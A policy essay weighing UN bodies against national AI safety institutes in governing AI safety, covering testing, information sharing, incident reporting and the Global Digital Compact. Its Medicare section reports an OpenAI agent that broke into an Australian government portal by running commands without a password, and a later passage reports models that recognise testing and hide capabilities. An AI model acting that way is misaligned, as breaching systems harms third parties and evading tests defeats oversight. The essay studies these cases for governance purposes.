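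Consensus slows negotiations and weakens the result. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes the resolution that created the Dialogue as a "minimum common denominator". Many Western governments wanted a panel of independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries insisted that states should shape it. A majority could pass a stronger resolution, but it would achieve little if the countries that host the AI companies ignored it. Negotiators accept weak texts to keep those governments involved.

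An assessor would have less trouble finding experts than an agency would. The Scientific Panel can draw on researchers from all over the world, as a similar UN-backed panel on climate has done for decades. An agency would need full-time staff able to examine a frontier model, and it would compete for them with companies that pay far more. Such an agency is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The advisory body itself recognized the limits of this comparison. Nuclear inspectors look for specific materials, and states control much of the supply, whereas AI has no such well-defined material and much of it is in private hands.

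### The American refusal

The attitude of the United States matters more than any of this. According to the Scientific Panel's report, as cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI (Axios, 2025). He argued that broad regulation stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny, and he dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. The next day, the United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue.

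CSIS points to a further reason in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which criticized international bodies for promoting burdensome rules and being open to growing Chinese influence. The plan called for countering that influence. An earlier administration might have tried to do so by taking a bigger part in the UN's work, but CSIS reads Kratsios's speech as a decision to shrink the role of international bodies instead.

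Kratsios (2026) went further at the New Delhi summit, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He criticised the Global Dialogue by name for maintaining an atmosphere of fear, and said that focusing on speculative risks would shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He instead offered them American technology, with loans to pay for it and volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps to help install it.

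Kratsios wanted governance to be local, but he also wanted American AI to be the world's "gold standard". CSIS notes that the order behind the American export programme aims to have American technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. The administration seems to object more to an international body setting the rules than to common rules themselves.

Kratsios also told his audience that international efforts were either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of national self-determination. That might be a fair criticism of a forum that never decides anything, or of an agency with power over governments, but it doesn't seem to apply to a scientific panel, which can give states useful information without taking away any of their authority.

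American conduct has been milder than the speeches. Brookings (2026) notes that the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and infers that the country may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures. In July 2026 the United States sent working-level officials to the Dialogue in Geneva. Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. In June, the United States and 34 other countries had signed their own statement on the opportunities of AI.

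The American refusal therefore harms some UN roles more than others. A forum can meet without senior Americans, although CSIS thinks their absence greatly reduces its near-term relevance. An assessor can work from published research. A coordinator would struggle to align standards that American companies ignore, and an agency would be unable to inspect most of what it was set up to cover.

A future American president might well return to international cooperation on AI. The first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and the Biden administration drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. But an agency that worked only under some American presidents would be a weak safeguard.

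### Can states govern AI at all?

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, has a more basic doubt about who would act. He was the advisory body's principal researcher, so he isn't hostile to the UN. In a review of a long book on global AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, he complains that Maas uses "we" more than 400 times without explaining who that is. States, international bodies and companies have different kinds of power over AI, and they may have no reason to use it for the same purpose.

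Private companies decide what to build, how fast to build it, what safeguards to add and when to release it, and a UN agreement binds them only if governments turn it into national law. Chesterman sees a sign of this difficulty in the Global Digital Compact, in which member states commit to making their digital laws comply with international law but merely "call on" technology companies to respect human rights.

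He thinks states have some power. American export controls have limited other countries' access to the chips that developers need for frontier models. In January 2025 the Biden administration also put controls on some advanced models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it. By mid-2026 cybersecurity worries had led President Trump to provide for government access to frontier models before release, but companies could choose whether to take part.

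All of these examples are American. A vote in the General Assembly gives a country no power over chips or companies, and most national institutes have no such power either.

Chesterman also thinks major international institutions come out of crises. The First World War produced the League of Nations, the Second produced the UN, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He writes that when governments discussed AI at the UN in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

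The advisory body partly agreed, and its members expected governments to reconsider an agency if the risks grew. They suggested possible triggers: the prospect of AI that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". But they warned that AI develops so fast that a response to a visible threat might come too late. If Chesterman is right about crises, governments are likely to wait for such a threat. The advisory body wanted experts to keep watch in the meantime and left any decision to start a formal process with member states.

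### A design for a UN-centred safety system

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), published by the World Internet Conference, is the fullest recent attempt to describe what a stronger UN would do. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, grew out of an annual event in China. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. Contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent and academics from several countries. Zeng and another contributor, the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, had both served on the UN advisory body.

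Much of the plan builds on what the UN already has and requires it only to host discussions, assess risks and coordinate work. The Scientific Panel would help identify and classify frontier risks and give early warning of them. Experts would discuss routine risks, while the most serious would go to senior officials or heads of government. A new mechanism would coordinate the work of UNESCO, the ITU, the Human Rights Council and other UN bodies, with the Global Digital Compact as the common platform.

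The final part of the plan is much more ambitious. The contributors suggest a global platform for AI safety and governance, with a mandate from the General Assembly and the UN's digital technology office as part of its base. It would set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". International conventions would gradually place obligations on states. An appendix lists 25 mechanisms, each with precedents from other fields. These are the ones that matter most for the UN's powers:

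| Proposed mechanism | Main precedent given | UN role it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Track the technology and warn of risks | UN-backed climate panel | Assessor |
| Take the gravest risks to heads of government | UN-backed climate panel | Forum |
| Get countries to recognise each other's standards | ICAO and the UN's shipping agency | Coordinator |
| Assess high-risk frontier models and report across borders | IAEA verification | Agency |
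| Review whether states keep their commitments | IAEA and World Trade Organization (WTO) reviews | Agency, or a forum for peer review |
| Settle disputes with enforceable rulings | WTO dispute settlement | Agency or court |
| Suspend risky experiments, halt a model's deployment, freeze funds | World Health Organization (WHO) emergency committee | Agency |

Halting a model's deployment is the most striking power on the list, but the WHO precedent doesn't support it. The WHO's emergency committee advises its director-general, who can declare an international health emergency and recommend measures. Governments may ignore the recommendations, and many have. The WHO can't close a border or a laboratory. The World Internet Conference describes the AI version as "rapid multinational coordination protocols", which might mean governments would agree to act together and each give orders at home. The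 appendix doesn't say who would decide that an emergency had begun, or what would happen if the government with authority over the company disagreed.

The other precedents also have limits. IAEA inspectors work under agreements that each state has signed. The WTO's appeals body is the part of the system that the report's contributors most want to copy, but it stopped functioning in 2019 because one large member, the United States, blocked the appointment of new judges.

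The design therefore eventually needs an agency, although its first stages don't. A General Assembly mandate could create the platform, but only a convention could oblige its members to admit inspectors or make companies hand over models. The platform would need the United States, which has rejected the whole idea, to take part, and China to let outsiders examine its companies' most advanced models.

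## The argument for national institutes, and ways to divide the work

The main reason to leave testing to the British and American institutes is that they already have some access to frontier models, which a UN platform with inspectors would first have to win. Supporters add that the institutes have staff who know how to run the tests, can handle secret material, and can keep up with new model releases.

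### What the institutes produce

The tools and guidance that the institutes give other testers are one measure of their technical ability. AISI, the British institute, gives away Inspect, a software framework for testing language models. It also showed other members a new Engineering Playbook at the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Around the same time, members finished the Network's first best-practice guidance, which is for testers outside the company that built a model.

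Suppose a tester in Nairobi wants to know whether a model could help an amateur break into a company's network. Under the guidance, she would first write down that question and choose a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) that fits it. A multiple-choice quiz on computer security wouldn't fit, because a model can recognise the name of an attack without being able to carry one out.

She would then set the scoring rules and the test conditions, such as how long the model may work on a task and how many attempts it gets. A model with ten attempts will usually do better than the same model with one, so two institutes using different conditions could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

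The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. A poor score may only reflect bad instructions or the wrong tools, so the tester would change them and try again. How hard she should try depends on what she wants to find out. According to the UK AI Security Institute, members agreed in February 2026 that some evaluations should look for a model's best performance and others for its performance in ordinary use. A test for dangerous abilities would normally look for the best performance, since an attacker will also try hard.

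Finally, she would keep detailed logs and read them. They might show that the model failed because software crashed, in which case the score means nothing. Members had agreed in February that even testers with little money should make checks like this. The members also wanted reports to state how uncertain the results are, give enough detail for others to repeat the test, and explain the main findings in language non-specialists can follow. The plain-language findings may help most governments more than the other two, since those governments have no testers of their own.

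The French institute wrote a companion piece for evaluators who are short of money, time or access. It recommends first working out who will use the result, what decision it will inform, and which findings would change that decision. A quick test can then show whether a longer one is worth running. This is good advice for a new institute in a developing country.

The February agreement included testing across languages and cultures, but disappointingly, languages are not among the four subjects that AISI lists in the July guidance.

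The institutes' record on speed is mixed. The American center has completed dozens of evaluations, which a UN body would struggle to match. But the Network took 20 months after its founding meeting to finish its first guidance, almost as long as the UN took to hold its first Global Dialogue. Technical guidance is harder to produce than a meeting, so the comparison is a little unfair to the Network. Still, the institutes seem to be much slower when they have to agree than when they work alone.

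### Whose access, and whose interests

An institute's access to unreleased models usually depends on voluntary agreements with companies. Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that a company that loses trust in an institute can stop giving it information unless the law requires it to, and that the institute may not know what to ask for.

The British and American governments have access because companies find it worthwhile to cooperate with them, not because access comes automatically with being a national institute. A company could sign a similar agreement with a UN body, but it is hard to see why it would, since the UN couldn't threaten to legislate if the company refused. Law is a more dependable basis for access than goodwill. The EU AI Office already has legal powers over companies, and Australia now plans to acquire some.

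The argument from secrecy is stronger. To test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, testers have to know what a working weapon requires, and governments share that knowledge only with officials they have vetted. They would not give it to a UN team with staff from rival states. International bodies can keep some secrets. States give the IAEA confidential details of their own nuclear plants, for example, but not instructions for making weapons.

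The institutes' closeness to their governments also makes them harder for outsiders to trust. The American center has promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the center takes part to advance testing practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The last phrase presumably refers mainly to China.

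In autumn 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well be right, but an official in Jakarta choosing between American and Chinese models would reasonably want a second opinion, preferably from a body that isn't trying to promote either country's technology. The Network's emphasis on repeatable tests helps when a model is free to download, because anyone with the skill and computing power can check the result, but outsiders can't check results on unreleased models.

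This is a reason to have more than one tester, including some outside the countries that make the models, but it only weakly supports having a single UN tester, which would depend on the same companies and governments for access.

### What institutes can safely share

At their first meeting, the Network's members promised to share research, the results of domestic tests, and technical tools "as appropriate", so each institute can decide what to share. Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, suggests how the British and American institutes should decide.

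They would first ask whether sharing a piece of information would help build agreement, trust or skills within the Network. If it would, they would ask whether it contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more powerful AI or threaten national security. Her answers fall into three groups:

- **Share by default:** lessons on how to run an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident.
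- **Decide case by case:** early research results, forecasts of what AI will be able to do, detailed test methods, and test results after a model's release.
- **Keep from the Network for now, though perhaps share with a close ally:** test results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets such as model weights, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

Leaks can help rivals as well as attackers, since a competing company or state can learn from test results which line of research is worth following. Even safety research can be harmful, because work that makes an AI system safer often makes it more reliable, and therefore more useful to whoever steals it.

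Thurnherr also gives reasons to share more. If institutes use similar tests and standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. But she warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture", in which all ten members adopt one method to avoid duplicating work and therefore miss the same problems.

Thurnherr's scheme makes sense for the two institutes, whose interests she set out to consider. It is less attractive for everyone else, because the institutes would withhold test results until after a model's release, when people may already be relying on it. She accepts that her categories are too broad and that some results are much more sensitive than others. With finer categories, an institute could probably warn other governments early about medical errors, for example, without revealing anything about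 weapons.

The UN couldn't avoid this problem. If a UN testing body shared its findings with all 193 member states, any of them could leak the findings, and if it kept them to itself, it would lose much of the advantage of being a UN body.

The cyber incidents that worry Thurnherr are attacks on AI companies. In 2026, however, an AI company's own system attacked someone else, and the victim had a much better claim to know about it.

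### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to make the server run commands without a password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

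Testing before release, the institutes' speciality, would have been of limited help. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards that public models have, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the breach during internal training and evaluation. An institute with very early access might have noticed that the model tended to work around obstacles. But the Network's guidance covers how to measure a model, and OpenAI's failure was in containing one. A UN panel could have published a general warning about agents. A UN agency with inspectors might have checked OpenAI's precautions, if the United States had let it in, but no such agency exists.

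Nobody outside OpenAI was likely to detect the breach either. The company had recorded it internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Neither the Network nor the UN had those records. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could in principle have noticed the intruder on its own server but did not. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. At this stage, having its own institute and belonging to the Network gave Australia no advantage in detecting the breach.

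The next failure was easier to avoid. OpenAI waited almost a month after recording the incident before it told anyone in Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more first, and had since learned that it was better to give a partial warning. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am, and staff first dealt with it almost 36 hours later.

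The Network could have helped here with very little effort. Its members could have agreed on what counts as an AI incident, a topic Thurnherr considers safe to discuss, and given the leading companies a named contact in each institute. But that would have covered only the members' own countries. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents, and companies will presumably find more victims in countries outside the Network.

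The UN is good at tasks like keeping a list of contacts for every country. Since 2024 it has kept a directory of government contacts that states use to reach each other about serious cyber incidents. A similar directory that AI companies could use wouldn't require inspectors, secret knowledge or a treaty, although nobody could make a company use it.

Once Services Australia had read the email, ordinary cybersecurity staff handled most of the response. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it to the national cybersecurity centre the same day. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only nine days after the email arrived, at about the same time as the prime minister's office. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* gives the institute the job of monitoring, testing and sharing information on AI, while regulators deal with harms in their own fields.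 In this case, the institute had no information to share until others told it about the incident. A country with no AI institute could have managed the first response just as well if it had a good cybersecurity agency. Without such an agency, it might not have acted on the email.

An institute could be more useful afterwards, when a government has to decide whether to believe the company's account. A country without one would find it hard to judge a claim about a review of billions of runs. It might also have trouble getting the company's attention. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Kwon travelled from the United States for the hearing. A small, poor country would probably not get the same treatment.

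Albanese was in New York for the UN General Assembly when he made the breach public. Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026) reports that he called for countries to work together on AI and told the Assembly that the UN's mission couldn't be left to the great powers alone. But his response to the breach was national. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he announced a taskforce of Australian bodies, including the institute, and said its findings would inform Australian legislation. That was reasonable, since the UN had no office that could have investigated.

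In November the government announced plans for a regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that break safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, which would give it a legal means of access to the models. Most members of the Network lack this. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes *Information Age*, asked where the government would find people able to do the work.

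The plan relies on Australia's attractiveness as a market. The standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A company might stay out of a much smaller market rather than comply, even though its agents could still reach that country's websites. Small countries would therefore gain the most from a common rule, agreed through a regional group or the UN. The companies may not resist a common rule on reporting, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

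### A network of networks

The Medicare case involved a company, a national cybersecurity agency, an institute and a parliament, and might have gone better with some help from the UN. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, think AI governance should generally be spread out like this. Their paper, which the Brookings Institution in Washington published just before the Paris summit, opposes a central body for AI and favours a "network of networks", in which groups of governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers each do what they do best.

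Kerry and colleagues think AI governance can work somewhat like the internet, which has no central authority and can send data along another path when one connection fails. Several groups would try different approaches, some of which would fail, and other groups would copy the ones that worked. Kerry and colleagues consider this duplication useful because a single body would be a single point of failure. They add that the United States and China are unlikely to cooperate deeply inside the UN, so any effort that depends on both will be slow or shallow.

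Their main example of a small group acting first and a larger one following is the G7. In 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 adopted a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. By early 2025, 49 governments outside the G7 had joined a group that supports the code, and the OECD had worked out how companies should report on their compliance.

The example shows that the method is quick but does little for the countries that complain of exclusion. Those 49 governments came to support a code that seven rich countries and the EU had negotiated. Kerry and colleagues recognize this problem and want to include more countries, especially in technical standards. The main international committee on AI standards has members from 59 countries, far more than the Network. But a country with no experts to send to the committee's meetings still won't have much influence.

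Events since February 2025 have tested the claim about resilience. When the United States lost interest in some of the Network's work, Britain took over as coordinator and the others carried on, much as Kerry and colleagues would have predicted. But no other body could fully replace the safety reports that the American center stopped publishing. Other governments can't work around the United States the way the internet sends data around a broken connection, unless American companies choose to help them.

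The comparison with the internet has another weakness, which Kerry and colleagues partly concede. The internet's loose governance kept data moving, but engineers had to add much of the security and privacy protection later, and harmful material spread easily. For AI systems that could help with weapons, fixing problems afterwards may be too late. Brookings receives money from Meta and Microsoft, which have an interest in light regulation, though it says that donations don't influence its findings.

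### When a problem needs an international answer

Two 2024 papers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, approach the division of work more systematically. The first, *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* by Claire Dennis and colleagues, looks for the issues that need cooperation between countries. Thurnherr lists the four factors that it emphasises:

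- **Cross-border effects:** what one country allows can harm people in another, as in the Medicare breach.
- **Interoperability:** countries gain if their tests and rules fit together.
- **Uneven capacity:** some governments can't do the work without help.
- **Regulatory arbitrage:** companies may move to wherever the rules are weakest.

These factors show when national action isn't enough, but a problem can need an international answer without needing the UN. Which countries need to take part also depends on the problem. Only the main testers need to agree to make test results comparable, so ten members may be plenty. To stop companies from moving to escape rules, governments need the agreement of any country that might attract them, which could be almost any country with cheap electricity and a friendly government. A programme for countries that lack capacity has to include those countries,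 few of which are in the Network.

The second Oxford paper, by Marta Ziosi and colleagues, is about the institutes' own roles. In Thurnherr's account, it stresses technical evaluation, work on standards, and international collaboration, but not enforcing rules. Australia's plan would divide the work in the same way, with the institute testing models and a separate regulator imposing penalties.

### Which route suits which function

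The table applies these arguments to the five functions of AI safety governance.

| Function | Better route | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | UN, with other reports alongside | Research is mostly public, and governments trust a report more if their own region's experts helped to write it |
| Testing | Institutes | Testers need skilled staff, access to models and sometimes secret knowledge |
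| Setting standards | Institutes for first drafts, wider bodies for adoption | Testers know which methods work, but everyone who must follow a standard should be able to object to it |
| Making and enforcing rules | National governments and the EU for enforcement, the UN for common limits | Only governments and the EU have legal power over companies, but limits that few countries accept are easy to escape |
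| Capacity-building | UN as organiser, with institutes as teachers | The countries that need help are in the UN, while much of the expertise is in the institutes |

The first row is the least certain. The overlap between the UN's panel and the report led by Yoshua Bengio seems justified, at least while both are new. Two independent reviews that agree are more convincing than one, and where they disagree, readers learn which findings are shaky. A critic could still object that the overlap wastes the time of scarce experts.

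Standards are the most likely source of conflict. The Network's guidance builds mainly on an American document. If members take the guidance to an international standards body as a finished text, other countries will be able to do little more than approve it or complain. It would be better to invite testers from India, Brazil and elsewhere to try the methods while members can still change them. Including China would be harder, since the American center says it takes part in the Network to counter authoritarian influence. But Chinese companies make some of the most capable models, and a standard that they ignored would leave a large gap.

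Kerry and colleagues agree that the UN has a vital role in capacity-building, because this work needs far more participants than a technical exercise such as probing a model for weaknesses. But they expect most of the money and practical work to come from elsewhere, including development banks, governments, charities and companies. For example, the UN could match a country that wants to test farm advice in Yoruba with an institute that knows how to design the test, but someone would still have to pay for it.

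Of the tasks in the table, setting rules leaves the least for the UN to do at present. A common limit, such as a ban on releasing models that give working instructions for a biological weapon, would need wide agreement to be fair and American agreement to be effective. The United States rejects global governance of AI, so for now countries that want binding rules will have to write them alone or with their neighbours.

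Incident reporting may be the best place to combine the two routes, because each can supply something the other lacks. The institutes could define an incident and help governments assess what companies tell them. The UN could keep a list of contacts for every member state, including those with no institute. Neither could oblige companies to report, but governments with large markets could pass laws requiring them to report incidents and to warn victims abroad as well as at home.

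## The Global Digital Compact as a forum for inclusion

The UN could keep a list of AI contacts for every country because every country belongs to it. But belonging is a low bar. A government can send people to UN meetings on AI for years and have nothing to show for it at home, so it helps to separate four degrees of inclusion:

- being present: the country has a seat, and somebody is sitting in it
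- being heard: other people take note of what its delegates say, for example in a summary or a scientific report
- changing the outcome: a text, an organisation or a decision turns out differently because of what the country did
- gaining from it: people in the country get money, skills, protection or better-tested AI that they would otherwise have lacked

Countries don't have to reach these in order. Even a government that has never had a seat in the Network can benefit from the testing software that the British institute gives away. A delegation can also get its preferred wording into a summary that has no practical effect.

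Most of what the UN now does on AI governance comes from the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted on 22 September 2024.

### What governments promised

The Compact covers internet access, online safety, data and AI, all outside the military domain. Its AI chapter had mostly taken shape by the UN's *GDC Rev 3* (2024), a draft dated 11 July. In that draft, governments recognise that AI governance needs "the full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries". They say they will study where AI is heading, help make countries' rules compatible, build capacity in developing countries and promote human oversight of AI systems. But they commit to creating only the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

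These promises are mainly about participation and being heard. The AI chapter contains little on safety. Governments call on standards bodies to develop AI standards that uphold safety, and elsewhere in the Compact they call on companies to build safeguards into model training and label AI-generated material. The AI chapter contains no promise to test models and no request that companies allow outside testing.

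Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations, during which the wording became more cautious. In the UN's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, governments aimed to "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". In the 26 June version, the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), they aimed only to "enhance international governance" of these technologies. Two weeks later, the negotiators had removed emerging technologies other than AI from the heading.

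Governments received the July draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless somebody objects by a deadline. The wording later changed. In the July draft, governments "invite" the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options" for capacity-building. In the final wording, which appears in *Objective 5.9*, a UN web page that tracks the commitment, they "request" him to do it, but the options are now "voluntary", and he must take account of the High-level Advisory Body's idea of a Global Fund on AI. It looks like a trade in which developing countries got a mention of the fund and the countries that would pay for it got an assurance that contributions would be optional.

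Civil society groups, including the World Wide Web Foundation and the CyberPeace Institute, also criticised the Compact's design, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. Other criticisms were that its basis in human rights law was too weak and that negotiators had made each version vaguer to keep everyone's support.

Russia objected most publicly. On the day of adoption, it proposed amending the Pact for the Future, the broader agreement to which the Compact is an annex, to stress that the UN must not intervene in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African countries, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote, although Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact. This is one of the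 clearer cases of developing countries changing an outcome, because the whole agreement might have failed if the Assembly had started to amend it.

### From promise to resolution

It took another eleven months to agree on how the Panel and the Dialogue would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks and, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, published an outline in February 2025 and five drafts between March and July. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, on 26 August.

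The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and do no testing. Each year they write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, and they can add shorter briefs on single subjects. Their two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, update the Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year.

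The selection process is a compromise between expert independence and government control. The Secretary-General holds an open call and draws up a list of 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them. He must put expertise first, but also balance regions and genders and include people from countries at different levels of technology. Governments can nominate candidates, and he must give these nominations "due consideration". No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest.

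The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of its seven subjects, which also include capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software. Governments, companies and other groups discuss these subjects and share what they have learned, but the Dialogue has no power to make decisions. Its two co-chairs write a summary of the meeting.

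The process might have led to a firmer outcome. In the draft of late June, as CADE describes it, it would have produced a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. By mid-July this had become a declaration for governments to negotiate. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" and pass the result to a review of the Compact. None of these texts would have bound a state. But a resolution would have stated particular positions in the Assembly's name, and governments would have had to vote on them or let them pass, whereas common understandings can be so vague that no government objects.

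The Assembly also gave the new bodies no budget, and the Secretary-General has to support them "within existing resources". The resolution encourages donors to pay for people from developing countries to travel to the meetings, so a poor country's attendance can depend on donations.

Negotiators tightened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts. A draft from early June (UN, 2025) limited only the Compact itself to the non-military domain. The draft of 17 July (UN, 2025) also limited the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to that domain, and negotiators kept this wording. CSIS interprets the exclusion as a sign that states prefer to discuss military AI in separate security forums.

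This is a serious gap in a safety forum, because the line between civilian and military AI is hard to draw. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, is useful to both a bank and an army. The Panel has already concluded that it can't cover military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. A country whose main concern is attack by a neighbour's AI systems will have to raise it in another forum.

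The resolution passed without a vote. According to the UN record of the meeting, Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but denied that it had compromised on capacity-building or on taking part in decisions. The American silence is more surprising, because at the same meeting the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet countries and was the only state to vote against it. Perhaps American diplomats thought the AI resolution was harmless by then.

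### Choosing the Panel

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel, and the Secretary-General proposed 40. When the names came before the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, for a term that began on 12 February. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Republic reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

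The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the UN record. Ukraine supported the Panel but had reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, because of what it described as his close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 experts as a single list, so Ukraine abstained on the whole list.

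Another 72 member states, more than a third of the UN's membership, did not vote on appointing a body meant to serve all members. Some may have lost their vote because they owed the UN money, and others may have had no delegate present.

The table groups the Panel's members by nationality into the UN's regional groups and compares each group's seats with the number it would have if seats were proportional to the number of states.

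| UN regional group | Member states | Seats on the Panel | Seats in proportion to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 11 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 11 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 6 |

The group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye, has two and a half times its proportional share. Every other group has less than its share, and Latin America is the most underrepresented. This may be fair, since the Secretary-General had to put expertise first and a large part of the world's AI research happens in Western countries. But it falls some way short of the "balanced geographic representation" in the resolution.

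By the World Bank's income groups at the time, 17 of the Panel's 40 members come from developing countries. That is far below those countries' share of the world's population, but well above their share of the Network, where they are one member in ten. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, the most that the resolution allows, even though the United States voted against the Panel.

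Nationality is also a rough guide to whose problems a researcher knows. Adji Bousso Dieng, who is listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton University, though that doesn't mean she no longer knows what Senegal is like.

After the vote, China told the new members it wanted capacity-building to be a core issue. Britain asked them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The British request was more useful, because readers can't judge a scientific panel's independence without knowing how it settles disagreements.

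### What the Panel found

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its first full report is due in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91 percent of notable models. At several steps in the supply chain, a single company holds 80 percent or more of the market. The Panel's examples are ASML for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC for making the chips, and NVIDIA for designing them.

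The Panel's main conclusion from this is that a country relying on foreign models and data centres may get access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards, and over how well it suits local needs. A cheap subscription to an American chatbot, for example, would be a gain, but it wouldn't help a government change the product. The Panel thinks coalitions of countries may have to pool money, data, computing power and talent to develop their own AI.

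The Panel's report is less careful about governance. It repeats the UN's figure of 118 excluded countries and says that they "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", but the figure comes from a count based on seven documents from 2019 to 2024. Within a week of the report's release, delegations from 163 countries were discussing AI governance in Geneva, and at least 80 of the 118 must have been among them.

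The Panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Without the kind of independent testing that drugs and aircraft go through, it writes, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The tests are also becoming less reliable. Models may have memorised the answers, and some can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. Nobody has a dependable way to detect a model that hides its capabilities. Unreliable tests are a problem for the institutes, whose main product is test results, as much as for anyone who relies on those results.

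In a statement released by the UN (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

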